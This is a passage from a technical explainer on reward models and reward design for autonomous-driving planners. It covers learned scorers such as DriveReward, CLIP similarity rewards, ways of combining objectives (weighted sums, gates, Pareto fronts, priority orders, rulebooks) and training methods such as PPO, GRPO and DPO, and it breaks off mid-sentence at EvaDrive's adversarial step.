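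The legality labels come from a larger vision-language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A trajectory scores 0 if this model detects a red-light violation, 0.5 if it detects only a solid-line crossing, and 1 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues add counterfactual trajectories to the recorded ones to obtain enough failures. They take some from a collection, choosing those that match the car's current motion, and others from planners. Many of these would hit something or leave the road in the given scene. About 30 per cent of the trajectories in the dataset fail command following, but legality violations remain rare.

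Each example also contains a written explanation. To produce it, a program draws the trajectory on the camera image and marks any collision points and places where the path leaves the road. Qwen3.5 receives this image and the scores the program has already computed, and writes reasons for those scores. The smaller model, DriveReward-1B, receives only the unmarked front-camera image, the navigation command, the car's speed and acceleration, and the trajectory as text. It generates its reasoning and then its scores, one token (a short piece of text) at a time.

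This changes the training loss, because the model now produces every output, including the progress score, by predicting the next token. Unlike squared error, this loss doesn't treat 0.6 as closer to 0.7 than to 0.1. Chen and colleagues added another loss that trains part of the network to match the features of VGGT, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional geometry from images. This is meant to help with spatial judgements, such as whether a path leaves the road.

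On 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test set, the model's scores matched the labels 80.6 per cent of the time for collisions, 81.2 per cent for drivable area, 99.9 per cent for command following and 97.6 per cent for legality. The best results among general-purpose models of up to 8 billion parameters, without special training, were 64.2 per cent for collisions, 63.9 per cent for drivable area, 80.1 per cent for command following and 80.6 per cent for legality.

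The two scores for physical safety were therefore the least accurate, with an error in almost one case in five. Accuracy also doesn't show how often the model passed a trajectory that would collide and how often it failed a safe one, although the first error is much more dangerous. The high figure for legality measures agreement with Qwen3.5, including any mistakes it made. It may also be high largely because violations are rare, since a model that gave almost every trajectory full marks could score well. Command following may be easy because the text contains both the command and the trajectory's coordinates, so the model may hardly need the image.

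The average error for progress was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 12, so an error of this size changes the PDMS by about 0.1 for a trajectory that passes the collision and drivable-area checks. That is twice the PDMS difference calculated earlier between turning ahead of the oncoming car and waiting.

Training on the written explanations made the largest difference among the components Chen and colleagues tested. Without them, accuracy fell to 71.3 per cent for collisions and 73.6 per cent for drivable area, and the progress error rose to 0.42. Removing the geometry loss lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on collisions and 0.4 on drivable area. Leaving out an earlier round of training on 800,000 questions and answers about driving made almost no difference.

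### Using the written scores

Chen and colleagues used the predicted PDMS as the reward for reinforcement learning on NAVSIM. Training with this reward raised the true PDMS of planners first trained by imitation, from 80.8 to 82.2 for one with 2 billion parameters and from 85.6 to 86.8 for one with 8 billion. With PDMS computed by rules as the reward, the same planners reached 83.3 and 87.9. The learned reward achieved a little over half of the improvement from the rule-based reward, despite its many errors on individual trajectories.

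They also added the model's scores for command following and legality to the rule-based formula, each with a weight of 2. The larger planner then reached 88.4, while the smaller one stayed at 83.3. Collision scores rose slightly for both, and progress fell slightly.

A closed-loop test used an 8-billion-parameter planner trained for Bench2Drive. The reward model was trained on real street scenes, with no further training on CARLA's computer-generated images.

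| Training of the planner | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| Learned PDMS as reward | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDMS as reward | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS plus learned command following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

The learned reward improved the driving score about three quarters as much as the rule-based reward did, so what it had learned transferred fairly well to synthetic images. But the planner was weak, and the reward may not help a stronger one. Even the best version completed only about 60 of the 220 routes successfully, and its driving score was far below the 85.65 that TransFuser++ achieved in the comparison by Tian and colleagues.

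The three rewards that raised the driving score also made the ride much less smooth, and comfort fell further with each gain in driving score. PDMS includes a comfort check, but almost every trajectory passes it. All the planners that Chen and colleagues tested on NAVSIM scored at least 99.8 per cent, so the check gives reinforcement learning almost no way to distinguish one trajectory from another. The check also examines each plan separately, so it misses the jerks that can occur in closed loop when a car keeps switching between plans that are each smooth. The ZTRS results make this second explanation plausible, since its extended comfort depended heavily on a penalty for such switches.

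Chen and colleagues also used the model to choose among four trajectories per scene from a planner called AdaThinkDrive. Without selection, the planner had a PDMS of 90.3. Choosing by the true score would raise this to 93.0, but choosing by the learned scores gave 90.5, less than a tenth of the possible gain. The trajectories chosen by the learned scores made more progress than the planner's usual output (87.1 against 84.4) but did worse on collisions (98.0 against 98.4), drivable area and time to collision. Choosing by the true score improved all four measures.

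### Similarity between a scene and a sentence

Some developers avoid trajectory labels altogether by describing good and bad driving in words. They use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which converts both images and text into vectors so that an image and a fitting description end up close together. The reward compares the current scene with one desirable and one undesirable description:

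r = ½ cos(v, u⁺) − ½ cos(v, u⁻)

Here v is the vector for the image, u⁺ and u⁻ are the vectors for the two descriptions, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares an overhead image with the descriptions "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road".

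A developer can write such sentences in minutes, but the result is a single number for the whole scene. Unlike the output of separate heads, it doesn't distinguish a risk of collision from a lack of progress. It also describes the situation the car is already in, whereas the reward models above score a plan before the car follows it.

A parked car also fits the sentence describing the desirable scene, because there is no crash. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained planners in CARLA with several earlier rewards based on such similarities. The planners trained with VLM-SR, RoboCLIP, VLM-RM and LORD averaged between 0.17 and 0.53 km/h and never completed a route without a collision. A planner trained with a version of LORD that added a speed term averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded on 67 per cent of routes.

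Wasif and colleagues' method, DriveMind, therefore adds a hand-written term that multiplies scores for speed, position in the lane, heading and stability. If any score is zero, the term is zero. When the scene differs enough from recent scenes, a second vision-language model writes new descriptions of the current danger and the desired outcome. A small network predicts the image vector one step ahead, and the reward also includes the predicted vector's similarity to the desired outcome.

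The complete system succeeded on 97 per cent of routes. It succeeded on 67 per cent without the similarity term, but barely moved and succeeded on none without the hand-written term. The similarity term therefore improves a reward that already specifies most of the driving task, but it can't replace the rest of that reward.

Wasif and colleagues also computed the similarity reward for 10,000 real dashcam images converted to overhead views. The average was 0.118, close to the 0.130 in CARLA, and they took this as evidence that the reward transfers to real scenes. But the averages could match even if the reward gave high scores to the wrong images, and the comparison includes no human judgement of which scenes were dangerous.

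Huang and colleagues use similarity to set a target speed. Suppose the similarities to the good and bad sentences are 0.26 and 0.20, which gives r = 0.03. With their suggested limits, the method maps the range from −0.1 to 0.2 onto 0 to 1, so r becomes 0.43. The target is then 43 per cent of the maximum speed, and the reward falls as the car's speed moves away from the target. As in DriveMind, the method multiplies this speed term by scores for lane position, heading and stability.

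CLIP can have trouble distinguishing a pedestrian on the pavement from one stepping into the road, so Huang and colleagues add a check that takes more computation. When an object detector finds a person, cyclist, motorcycle or animal, a larger vision-language model examines several recent camera frames and describes the risk. CLIP then compares the scene with that description. The detector triggered this check in about 11 per cent of frames in quiet scenes and 66 per cent in dense traffic. These models are all needed only during training, so they don't slow the finished planner.

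In CARLA, the average collision speed was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest earlier method based on vision-language models. Collisions also remained rare when Huang and colleagues removed the explicit collision penalty, and they credit this to the semantic reward alone. But in their setup a collision ends the episode, and each step before it earns a reward between 0 and 1, so a policy that crashes still loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

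## Combining the scores into a decision

A reward model with separate heads produces a list of scores for each trajectory, so developers need a rule for choosing among trajectories. They can add the scores with weights, multiply some of them, discard only the trajectories that score worse than another on every objective, or rank the objectives by priority. These rules can select different trajectories from the same scores.

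### Weighted sums

The weighted sum used earlier for the left turn has the general form

R(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + … + w_K r_K(s, a)

The weights determine how much of one score offsets a loss in another. With weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.4 for progress, a gain of 0.125 in progress offsets a loss of 0.1 in safety, whether safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most driving papers added their reward terms without weights. Developers who use weights mostly tune them by hand, with little to guide them, and the best weights can change from one manoeuvre to another. Learning the weights from recorded driving takes a lot of computation and varied data. Jiao and colleagues tried and failed to learn them for EvaDrive.

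A single reward can also hide the fact that someone chose weights. *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the reward of DeepDrive Zero, a driving simulator. In the simulator's hardest scenario, which includes an unprotected left turn, the reward was a weighted sum of six objectives: distance to the destination, arrival, g-force, jerk, collisions and lane violations.

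Even a developer who tries every possible weight can miss a good compromise. Suppose three trajectories have the safety and progress scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With weight w on safety and 1 − w on progress, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the compromise never has the highest total, although neither of the other trajectories beats it on both objectives. As the developer lowers w past 0.5, the choice jumps from the trajectory with a progress score of 0 to the one with a safety score of 0.

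On a graph of safety against progress, the compromise lies just below the straight line between the other two points, so no value of w makes the weighted sum select it. If the compromise scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

One defence of the weighted sum is that alternating between the two extreme trajectories gives an average of 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than 0.45. But half of those drives would have a safety score of 0. Whether the average is a good guide depends on how the developer applies a *utility function*, which turns several scores into one number. Ajridi and colleagues explain that a developer can either average the scores across drives and then compute the utility, or compute the utility of each drive and then average the utilities.

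For a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the scores are averaged across drives before or after computing the utility. For other functions, the order can reverse the ranking. Suppose the utility is safety multiplied by progress. Alternating between the extremes has a utility of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the averaging comes first, but 0 if it comes second, because each drive has a utility of 0. The compromise has a utility of about 0.20 either way. Computing the utility of each drive first makes more sense for a car, because a safe drive doesn't compensate anyone for a crash on another drive.

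### Multiplying by the safety scores

PDMS follows this second order, since *NAVSIM* computes it for each scene and then averages over scenes. Its multipliers for at-fault collisions and drivable area are *gates*, factors that can each reduce the whole score to 0.

The gate works almost like a ban on collisions when the outcome of each trajectory is certain, but not when it is uncertain. Suppose a cautious trajectory has a progress score of 0.8 and full marks on everything else. Its PDMS is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. A faster trajectory has a progress score of 1 and a PDMS of 1 unless it has an at-fault collision with another road user, which has probability p and reduces its PDMS to 0. Its expected PDMS is 1 − p, which is higher than the cautious trajectory's 0.917 if p is below 0.083.

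A policy that maximises the expected score will therefore accept up to 8.3 per cent extra risk of an at-fault collision in a four-second scene for this gain in progress. A car that took the maximum risk in every scene would crash after 12 scenes on average, or 48 seconds of driving. Knox and colleagues have compared the risks allowed under published reward functions with human crash rates.

The acceptable risk depends on what the car could gain and what it might hit:

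| Choice | Collision risk at which both options score the same |
|---|---|
| Progress of 0.8 without risk, or 1 with a risk of hitting a road user | 8.3% |
| The same choice, scored by EPDMS | 6.3% |
| The same choice, with a risk of hitting a static object | 16.7% |
| No progress without risk, or full progress with a risk of hitting a road user | 41.7% |

The acceptable risk doubles for static objects because hitting one only halves the score. In the last case, the stationary car scores 7/12, so taking a 40 per cent chance of hitting someone would still give a higher expected score.

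These figures assume that the faster trajectory passes the time-to-collision check whenever it doesn't crash. That is plausible when a pedestrian may or may not step out from behind a van. If the car is closing in on a visible vehicle, the faster trajectory will probably fail the check even when it avoids a collision. It would then score at most 0.58, and the policy would prefer the cautious one.

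NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so each trajectory has only one outcome in a given scene. But the policy can't determine that outcome when it plans, because its sensor data fit many possible scenes. Training therefore rewards the trajectories that do best on average across those scenes. A reward model adds further uncertainty, because its collision head outputs a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

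*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines such predictions to select a trajectory. It multiplies the predicted scores for collisions and drivable area by the sum of those for progress, time to collision and comfort, each with a weight of 1. Lowering the predicted collision score from 1 to 0.95 therefore reduces the total by only 5 per cent. If time to collision and comfort both score 1, raising predicted progress from 0.8 to 1 increases the sum from 2.8 to 3, or by about 7 per cent, which outweighs that reduction.

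The gate also tends to put the best scores right next to the worst. Progress keeps adding to the score until the car goes slightly too far or too fast, and then the score drops to 0. FlowR2A, whose network generates trajectories to match requested scores, provides evidence of this. When Li and colleagues raised the requested PDMS from 0.95 to 1, average progress rose from 85.1 to 88.4, but the collision score fell from 98.6 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision score from 95.6 to 92.6. The trajectories were worse overall, with the true PDMS falling from 90.3 to 89.6.

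A real constraint would set a maximum collision probability and compare progress only among trajectories below it, as constrained reinforcement learning tries to do. A gate has no such limit, so enough progress can always offset a little more risk.

### Pareto selection

Developers can avoid exchange rates by discarding only trajectories that are clearly inferior. Trajectory a *Pareto-dominates* trajectory b if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one:

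rᵢ(a) ≥ rᵢ(b) for every i, and rᵢ(a) > rᵢ(b) for at least one i

The trajectories that no other trajectory dominates form the Pareto front.

All three candidates for the left turn are on the Pareto front. Turning ahead makes the most progress, waiting is the safest, and rolling forward is safer than turning ahead and makes more progress than waiting. Suppose the planner adds a fourth trajectory that also rolls forward but brakes more gently, which raises comfort from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged. It dominates the jerky version, so the planner can discard the jerky version however much comfort matters.

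Three trajectories remain, and another rule is needed to choose among them. Ajridi and colleagues describe the Pareto front as a natural solution when the user's preferences are unknown during training. The system learns a set of policies, and the user picks one later. A car in a junction can't wait for someone to pick, so its developers have to set the final rule in advance. EvaDrive also includes a Pareto step.

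Dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If the scores of two trajectories were independent and never tied, the chance that one trajectory dominated the other would be 50 per cent with two objectives but less than 1 per cent with eight. Real driving scores are not independent, and they can tie, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

The front can also contain terrible trajectories. If one trajectory makes more progress than all the others, nothing can dominate it, even if it runs into a pedestrian. Computing the front before applying a weighted sum doesn't change the final choice, because with positive weights the trajectory with the highest total is always on the front.

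### Priority orders

A *lexicographic order* ranks the objectives by importance and prefers the trajectory that scores higher on the most important objective on which the two differ. If safety comes first in the left turn, waiting beats rolling forward because it scores 1.0 on safety and rolling forward scores 0.9. Progress and comfort would matter only if the safety scores were equal. No gain in progress can make up for a loss of safety, so the trade-off that weakens the gate doesn't arise.

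The same strictness is the main objection to lexicographic orders. Waiting would still win even if rolling forward had a safety score of 0.999. Predicted scores are rarely exactly equal, so the top objective would determine almost every choice. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a strict order can favour a negligible gain in clearance over substantial progress, and the car may then stay where it is.

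One option is to set a threshold for each objective and treat every score above it as good enough. With a safety threshold of 0.85, both waiting and rolling forward pass, so the planner chooses rolling forward because it scores higher on progress. According to the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues, Li and Czarnecki used thresholds in a planner that ranked correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. But someone has to choose each threshold by hand, and the method can't represent two objectives of equal importance. A threshold of 0.85 also treats scores of 0.84 and 0.86 very differently, while treating 0.86 and 1 the same.

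Another reply is to treat two scores as equal when they differ by no more than a tolerance ε. This avoids the sharp cut-off but can make the comparisons circular. Suppose ε is 0.2 for safety and the order is safety, then progress:

| Trajectory | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.0 |

A and B count as equally safe, so B beats A on progress. B and C also count as equally safe, so C beats B on progress. But A is safer than C by more than the tolerance, so A beats C, and every trajectory loses to another one. A developer can avoid this cycle by comparing all three trajectories on one objective at a time. C is eliminated on safety because A is so much safer, and B then beats A on progress.

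### Rulebooks

A single ranking also forces developers to take a position on every pair of objectives, even when nobody has a good reason to prefer either. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues propose a more flexible format, which they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of these rules with priorities between some of them. Two rules can also rank equally or be left unranked relative to each other.

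Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If the rules form a single ranked list, this is the lexicographic order.

In one rulebook example, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a stops behind the obstacle, b squeezes past within the lane, and c and d pass with more clearance but cross the lane boundary, with d taking the longest path. Not getting blocked has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance fall between them and are not ranked against each other. The rulebook therefore ranks b above a, and c above d above a, but does not rank b against c. Putting clearance above lane keeping selects c, and the reverse selects b.

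The same format can express why a driver should usually cross the line to pass a stopped delivery van, whereas the EPDMS formula without its filter gave a higher score to staying behind. It also lets several people divide the work. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A government could therefore set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and manufacturers could add the rest without overturning the government's choices.

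Some weights can remain, because a weighted sum is one permitted way to merge rules of equal rank. In Censi and colleagues' experiment with a lane change near a junction, the path depended on the weight they gave to turning smoothly.

A rulebook can also rank outcomes that are all bad, which PDMS can't do for at-fault collisions with road users. In another test, the planning software suddenly receives data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and can't stop in time. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to brake and lowers the speed of impact. When the rulebook gives higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on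 the wrong side.

The second rulebook therefore allows a harder impact to avoid blame. Many people would object, and a rulebook doesn't resolve the disagreement, but it makes the choice easier to see than a set of weights would. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should come from public debate and regulation rather than engineers.

At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They also suggested learning some of the less important rules from data, and argued that even malicious data couldn't compromise safety as long as the safety rules stayed at the top. But this protection requires reliable safety rules. If a reward model supplies the collision score, the top rule is a learned prediction, and any error in that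 prediction overrides all the rules below it.

### Priorities with a tolerance

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* applies priorities and a tolerance to reinforcement learning. Its method, Pr-IQN, ranks safety (collisions and leaving the road) first, followed by risk (which includes clearance), lane keeping, progress and comfort. Its predictions come from value functions, not a reward model. Each action combines a target speed with a sideways position in the lane, and separate software turns it into a trajectory.

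The network has one head per objective. Each head predicts a range of possible returns for every action, in the form of quantiles such as the median. Pr-IQN puts these on a common scale and then chooses an action as follows:

1. For the current objective, it finds the best value that any action achieves at each quantile. Together these values form an ideal, Z*.
2. It scores each action by its average distance from the ideal: score(a) = −(1/n) Σ |Z*ₖ − Zₖ(a)|, where Zₖ(a) is the action's value at quantile k and n is the number of quantiles.
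3. If two scores differ by more than ε, the action with the higher score dominates. Otherwise the pair remains undecided.
4. It removes the dominated actions and moves to the next objective, where it compares only undecided pairs. A lower objective can't reverse an earlier decision.
5. It picks at random from the actions that remain at the end.

The order also affects training. Ordinary value learning with several objectives would train the progress head as if the car's next action will be the best one for progress. Pr-IQN picks that best action only from those still left at the progress step, so the head doesn't learn to predict progress that would require an unsafe action.

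As written, the formula for the comparison in steps 2 and 3 uses only average returns, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as using the full distribution. The ideal is at least as high as the action's value at every quantile, so the score equals the action's average minus the ideal's average. The ideal is the same for all actions, so it cancels out when the method subtracts one score from another. An action that loses no points nine times out of ten and 10 points the tenth time would therefore score the same as one that always loses 1 point. Any benefit over a weighted sum is more likely to come from the priorities and the tolerance than from attention to rare bad outcomes.

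Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights, on one T-junction and two four-way junctions that the planners hadn't encountered in training. They trained each planner three times and tested each version in three runs. The table shows results in per cent at half and full traffic density. IQN is an existing method that they trained on a weighted sum. MA-IQN predicts each objective separately but chooses actions by their average.

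| Planner | Collisions, half density | Collisions, full density | Success, half density | Success, full density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 24.8 | 53.8 | 73.7 | 43.4 |
| MA-IQN, average across objectives | 40.3 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 39.1 |
| Pr-IQN, ε = 0.4 | 21.7 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Pr-IQN, ε = 0.2 | 17.5 | 35.3 | 81.6 | 63.7 |
| Pr-IQN, ε = 0.2, priorities only when choosing | 13.6 | 33.5 | 81.6 | 61.2 |

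In full traffic, Pr-IQN with the smaller tolerance succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than the weighted sum and had about a third fewer collisions. With the larger tolerance, most of this advantage disappeared. The tolerance therefore matters as much as the order, and it is no easier to choose than a weight. It applies to rescaled returns, so a developer can't read it as an acceptable probability of a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test a strict order, where the tolerance is zero, so their results don't show whether it would leave the car standing still.

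Although the method puts safety first, the last row shows that using its priorities in training as well as in choosing actions slightly increased the collision rate, from 13.6 to 17.5 per cent at half density and from 33.5 to 35.3 per cent at full density. It also reduced the number of drives that ended with neither a crash nor success, so the success rate didn't fall. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they don't support the idea that training with the priorities reduces collisions.

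The comparison with IQN covers only one set of weights, so another set might have done better. Even the safest version collided in a third of its drives through full traffic, so these results only compare the rules with each other and don't show that any of them is ready for the road.

### What a single number hides

A priority order can select a trajectory without computing a total score, but benchmarks still report a total, and most training algorithms still need one. In FlowR2A, Li and colleagues note that a total can hide why a trajectory scored badly, because a network that receives only a score of zero can't distinguish a trajectory that hits another road user from one that stays where it is.

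The example doesn't quite fit PDMS, which gives a stationary car 0.58 if it passes all the other checks. But turning left just ahead of the oncoming car also scored 0.58, so a stationary car and a near miss can get the same score. A score of 0 can result from either a collision or a wheel off the road.

Li and colleagues measured how much this lost information matters by training FlowR2A with different descriptions of each trajectory. With only the total score, its single proposals reached a PDMS of 84.5. Adding the subscores raised this to 86.7, and replacing the pass-or-fail labels for time to collision and drivable area with values for each moment of the trajectory raised it further to 89.4. Most of the last gain came from safety, as the time-to-collision score rose from 88.8 to 94.9 while progress hardly changed.

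Finished planners with different strengths can also get the same total score. When Li and colleagues doubled the weight of time to collision in FlowR2A's selector, the collision score rose from 98.8 to 99.0 and the time-to-collision score from 96.0 to 96.8, while progress fell from 90.1 to 89.0. The PDMS was 92.8 with either weight.

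## Training a planner against the reward model

Training algorithms differ mainly in how they turn a trajectory's score into a change in the policy's parameters.

### From a score to an update

The basic method is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[r(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here J is the average reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy outputs trajectory a in scene s, and E is an average over scenes and sampled trajectories. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of trajectory a fastest. The algorithm samples a trajectory, scores it and moves the parameters in that direction, taking a larger step when the reward is higher. It uses only the value of the reward, so it also works when the reward is a rule with no useful gradient.

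Raw rewards make this update noisy because they are often all positive. With the weights used earlier for the left turn, even the worst of the three candidates scores 0.64, so sampling that candidate would raise its probability. Most algorithms therefore subtract the expected reward from the raw reward and use the result, called the advantage A. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the gradient vary less from sample to sample.

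The formula also requires a probability for each trajectory. A planner that chooses from a fixed set of trajectories assigns a probability to each one, and a planner that outputs its trajectory as tokens can multiply the token probabilities. Diffusion planners have no such simple expression for the probability. Yang and colleagues describe Flow-GRPO, which adapts the update to a related type of planner that also produces trajectories by denoising.

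After an update, the old samples no longer represent what the policy would propose, so one batch supports only a small change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind IRL-VLA, takes several steps on the same batch but removes the incentive for large ones. With ρ as the trajectory's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)]

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a trajectory with a positive advantage has a probability of 0.10. The objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat. For a negative advantage, it stops rising once the probability has fallen to 0.08. If a bad trajectory has instead become more probable, the minimum keeps the full penalty in place, so PPO can still correct the mistake.

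These limits reset with each batch. Ten batches could raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.62 without exceeding the limit in any batch. Clipping therefore doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy, so developers add a KL penalty to do that.

### Comparing trajectories within a group

PPO normally needs a value function to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several trajectories for the same scene and comparing each with the others:

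Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The table shows this for the left turn, including the gentler version of rolling forward. With the same weights as before, the mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.041.

| Trajectory | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn ahead of the oncoming car | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.73 |
| Wait behind the line | 0.64 | −0.05 | −1.21 |
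| Roll forward, brake sharply, turn behind it | 0.72 | +0.03 | +0.73 |
| Roll forward, brake gently, turn behind it | 0.74 | +0.05 | +1.21 |

The update makes both versions of rolling forward more probable. Waiting is the safest option, but its probability falls the most because it scores lowest under the weights.

If all four trajectories had the same reward, every difference would be zero and the reward would contribute nothing to the update. Yang and colleagues consider such ties especially common in driving. After imitation learning, a policy's samples stay close to human driving, and in routine scenes nearly all of them get high scores. A tie can also occur in a dangerous scene, where the policy needs to improve, if every sample crashes and gets a PDMS of 0.

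Near-ties cause a different problem if the method divides by the standard deviation, because tiny differences in reward then produce full-sized advantages. For example, rewards of 0.6897, 0.6895, 0.6903 and 0.6905 give the same advantages as those in the table. Yang and colleagues write that similar rewards lead to small advantages, but this is true only without the division. A difference of 0.0002 in a rule-based reward may be real, but a learned reward model usually has much larger errors than that, so GRPO can make a full-sized update based on noise.

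Developers have tried to fix this by changing either the groups or the updates. Among the methods Yang and colleagues review, DIAL fills each group with trajectories for different driving intentions, and SafeAlign-VLA includes good and bad candidates from risky scenes. SCORP applies or skips an update depending on the variance of the rewards within the group. When every reward in a group is zero, ELF-VLA gives the policy feedback on what went wrong in its planning, reasoning or execution.

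### Preference optimisation

A developer who has comparisons between trajectories can train the policy on them directly, without first fitting a reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a preferred trajectory a⁺ and a rejected trajectory a⁻ is

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)) − log(π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s))])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets how much a given change in probability counts. This is the Bradley–Terry model with each trajectory's score replaced by β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under π_ref.

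At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred trajectory and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.22. But halving the preferred trajectory's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth of its initial value gives the same loss. In that case, the probability taken from both goes to trajectories outside the comparison, which may be worse than either.

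The policy learns little from comparing two trajectories that hardly differ in safety or comfort, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal. According to Yang and colleagues, DriveDPO ranks trajectories by combining similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so a human-like but unsafe trajectory can be the rejected one. TakeAD builds its pairs from moments when a human expert had to take over.

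Pairs also leave many usable candidates out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, present a planner called EMPlan that learns from unpaired good and bad trajectories. For each candidate, they compute

R = ω₁ log S_im + ω₂ log NC + ω₃ log DAC + ω₄ log((5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12)

where S_im measures similarity to human driving and the ω values are weights set by hand. The logarithms make a near-zero collision score very costly, because lowering NC from 1 to 0.01 changes log NC by −4.6.

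EMPlan keeps the 25% of candidates closest to the human trajectory. Those with R above −0.6 count as desirable and those below −1.0 as undesirable. The rest, which are safe but not especially good, help to set a reference level. Training then uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation to favour the desirable trajectories and penalise the undesirable ones. Chen and colleagues also train directly on the rewards, because preference optimisation alone can be unstable and let the policy drift.

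Fixed thresholds also produce ties. If every remaining candidate scores above −0.6, they all count as desirable, and only the direct reward loss can rank them. The similarity filter removes good manoeuvres that the recorded driver didn't choose. For example, if the driver waited at the junction, a safe left turn might never enter the preference data.

### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the policy samples N trajectories and the car follows the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and the result depends on how likely the samples are to include a good trajectory. If 5 per cent of a policy's proposals in a scene are good, 16 samples have a 56 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one proposal in a thousand is good, the chance is 1.6 per cent. More samples would raise the chance, but the car has little time to compute them.

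When performance stops improving as N grows, either the policy's proposals or the scoring model may be at fault. Yang and colleagues suggest that it is probably the proposals, but in the selection test of DriveReward by Chen and colleagues, the policy had already proposed better trajectories and the reward model failed to pick them. Selecting once with the true scores shows which of the two needs work.

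### How EvaDrive proposes and scores trajectories

EvaDrive, by Jiao and colleagues at Xiaomi and several universities, combines reinforcement learning with selection and alternates between training the planner and training the reward model. Its planner uses images from three cameras and data on the car's current motion. A small network uses the motion data to produce 64 rough trajectories, which the planner improves in two stages.

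In the first stage, an attention layer combines each trajectory with the image features and the car's past path. A mask stops earlier waypoints from drawing on later ones, so the network learns sequences such as braking before a turn. The second stage adds noise to the result, then removes it in a single step, whereas most diffusion models need several.

The reward model is a small network trained on the simulator's subscores to predict one score per objective. Its input is the planner's features for a trajectory, reduced to one vector by taking the largest value of each feature over time. Reusing these features saves computation, but the reward model can't account for anything they leave out. Jiao and colleagues don't explain how they obtain these features for recorded expert trajectories, which the reward model has to score during training.

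Planning proceeds in rounds. In round t, the planner finds the Pareto front of its candidates Aₜ and samples M members of it, ã₁ to ã_M, to guide the next round:

Aₜ₊₁ = π(s, ã₁, …, ã_M)

In the left turn, the next round could explore variations on waiting, turning ahead and rolling forward gently, whereas a weighted sum would keep only one of them. The main text describes sampling from the front with equal probability, but the appendix describes giving a higher probability to trajectories whose scores are far from their neighbours', which preserves more variety.

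Jiao and colleagues measured how the number of rounds affects the result:

| Rounds | PDMS | Time | Average size of the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1 | 45 ms | – |
| 2 | 94.9 | 69 ms | 8.5 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 104 ms | 6.1 |
| 4 | 93.6 | 145 ms | 3.2 |

They chose two rounds. With four, most of the improvement disappears, which they attribute to less varied candidates, accumulating errors and too much attention to small details. The shrinking front supports the first explanation. PDMS rose from 90.5 with 16 candidates per round to 94.85 with 64, then stayed the same with 128.

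### The adversarial step

Jiao and colleagues also set the planner and the reward model against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce convincing examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. For objective i, they define

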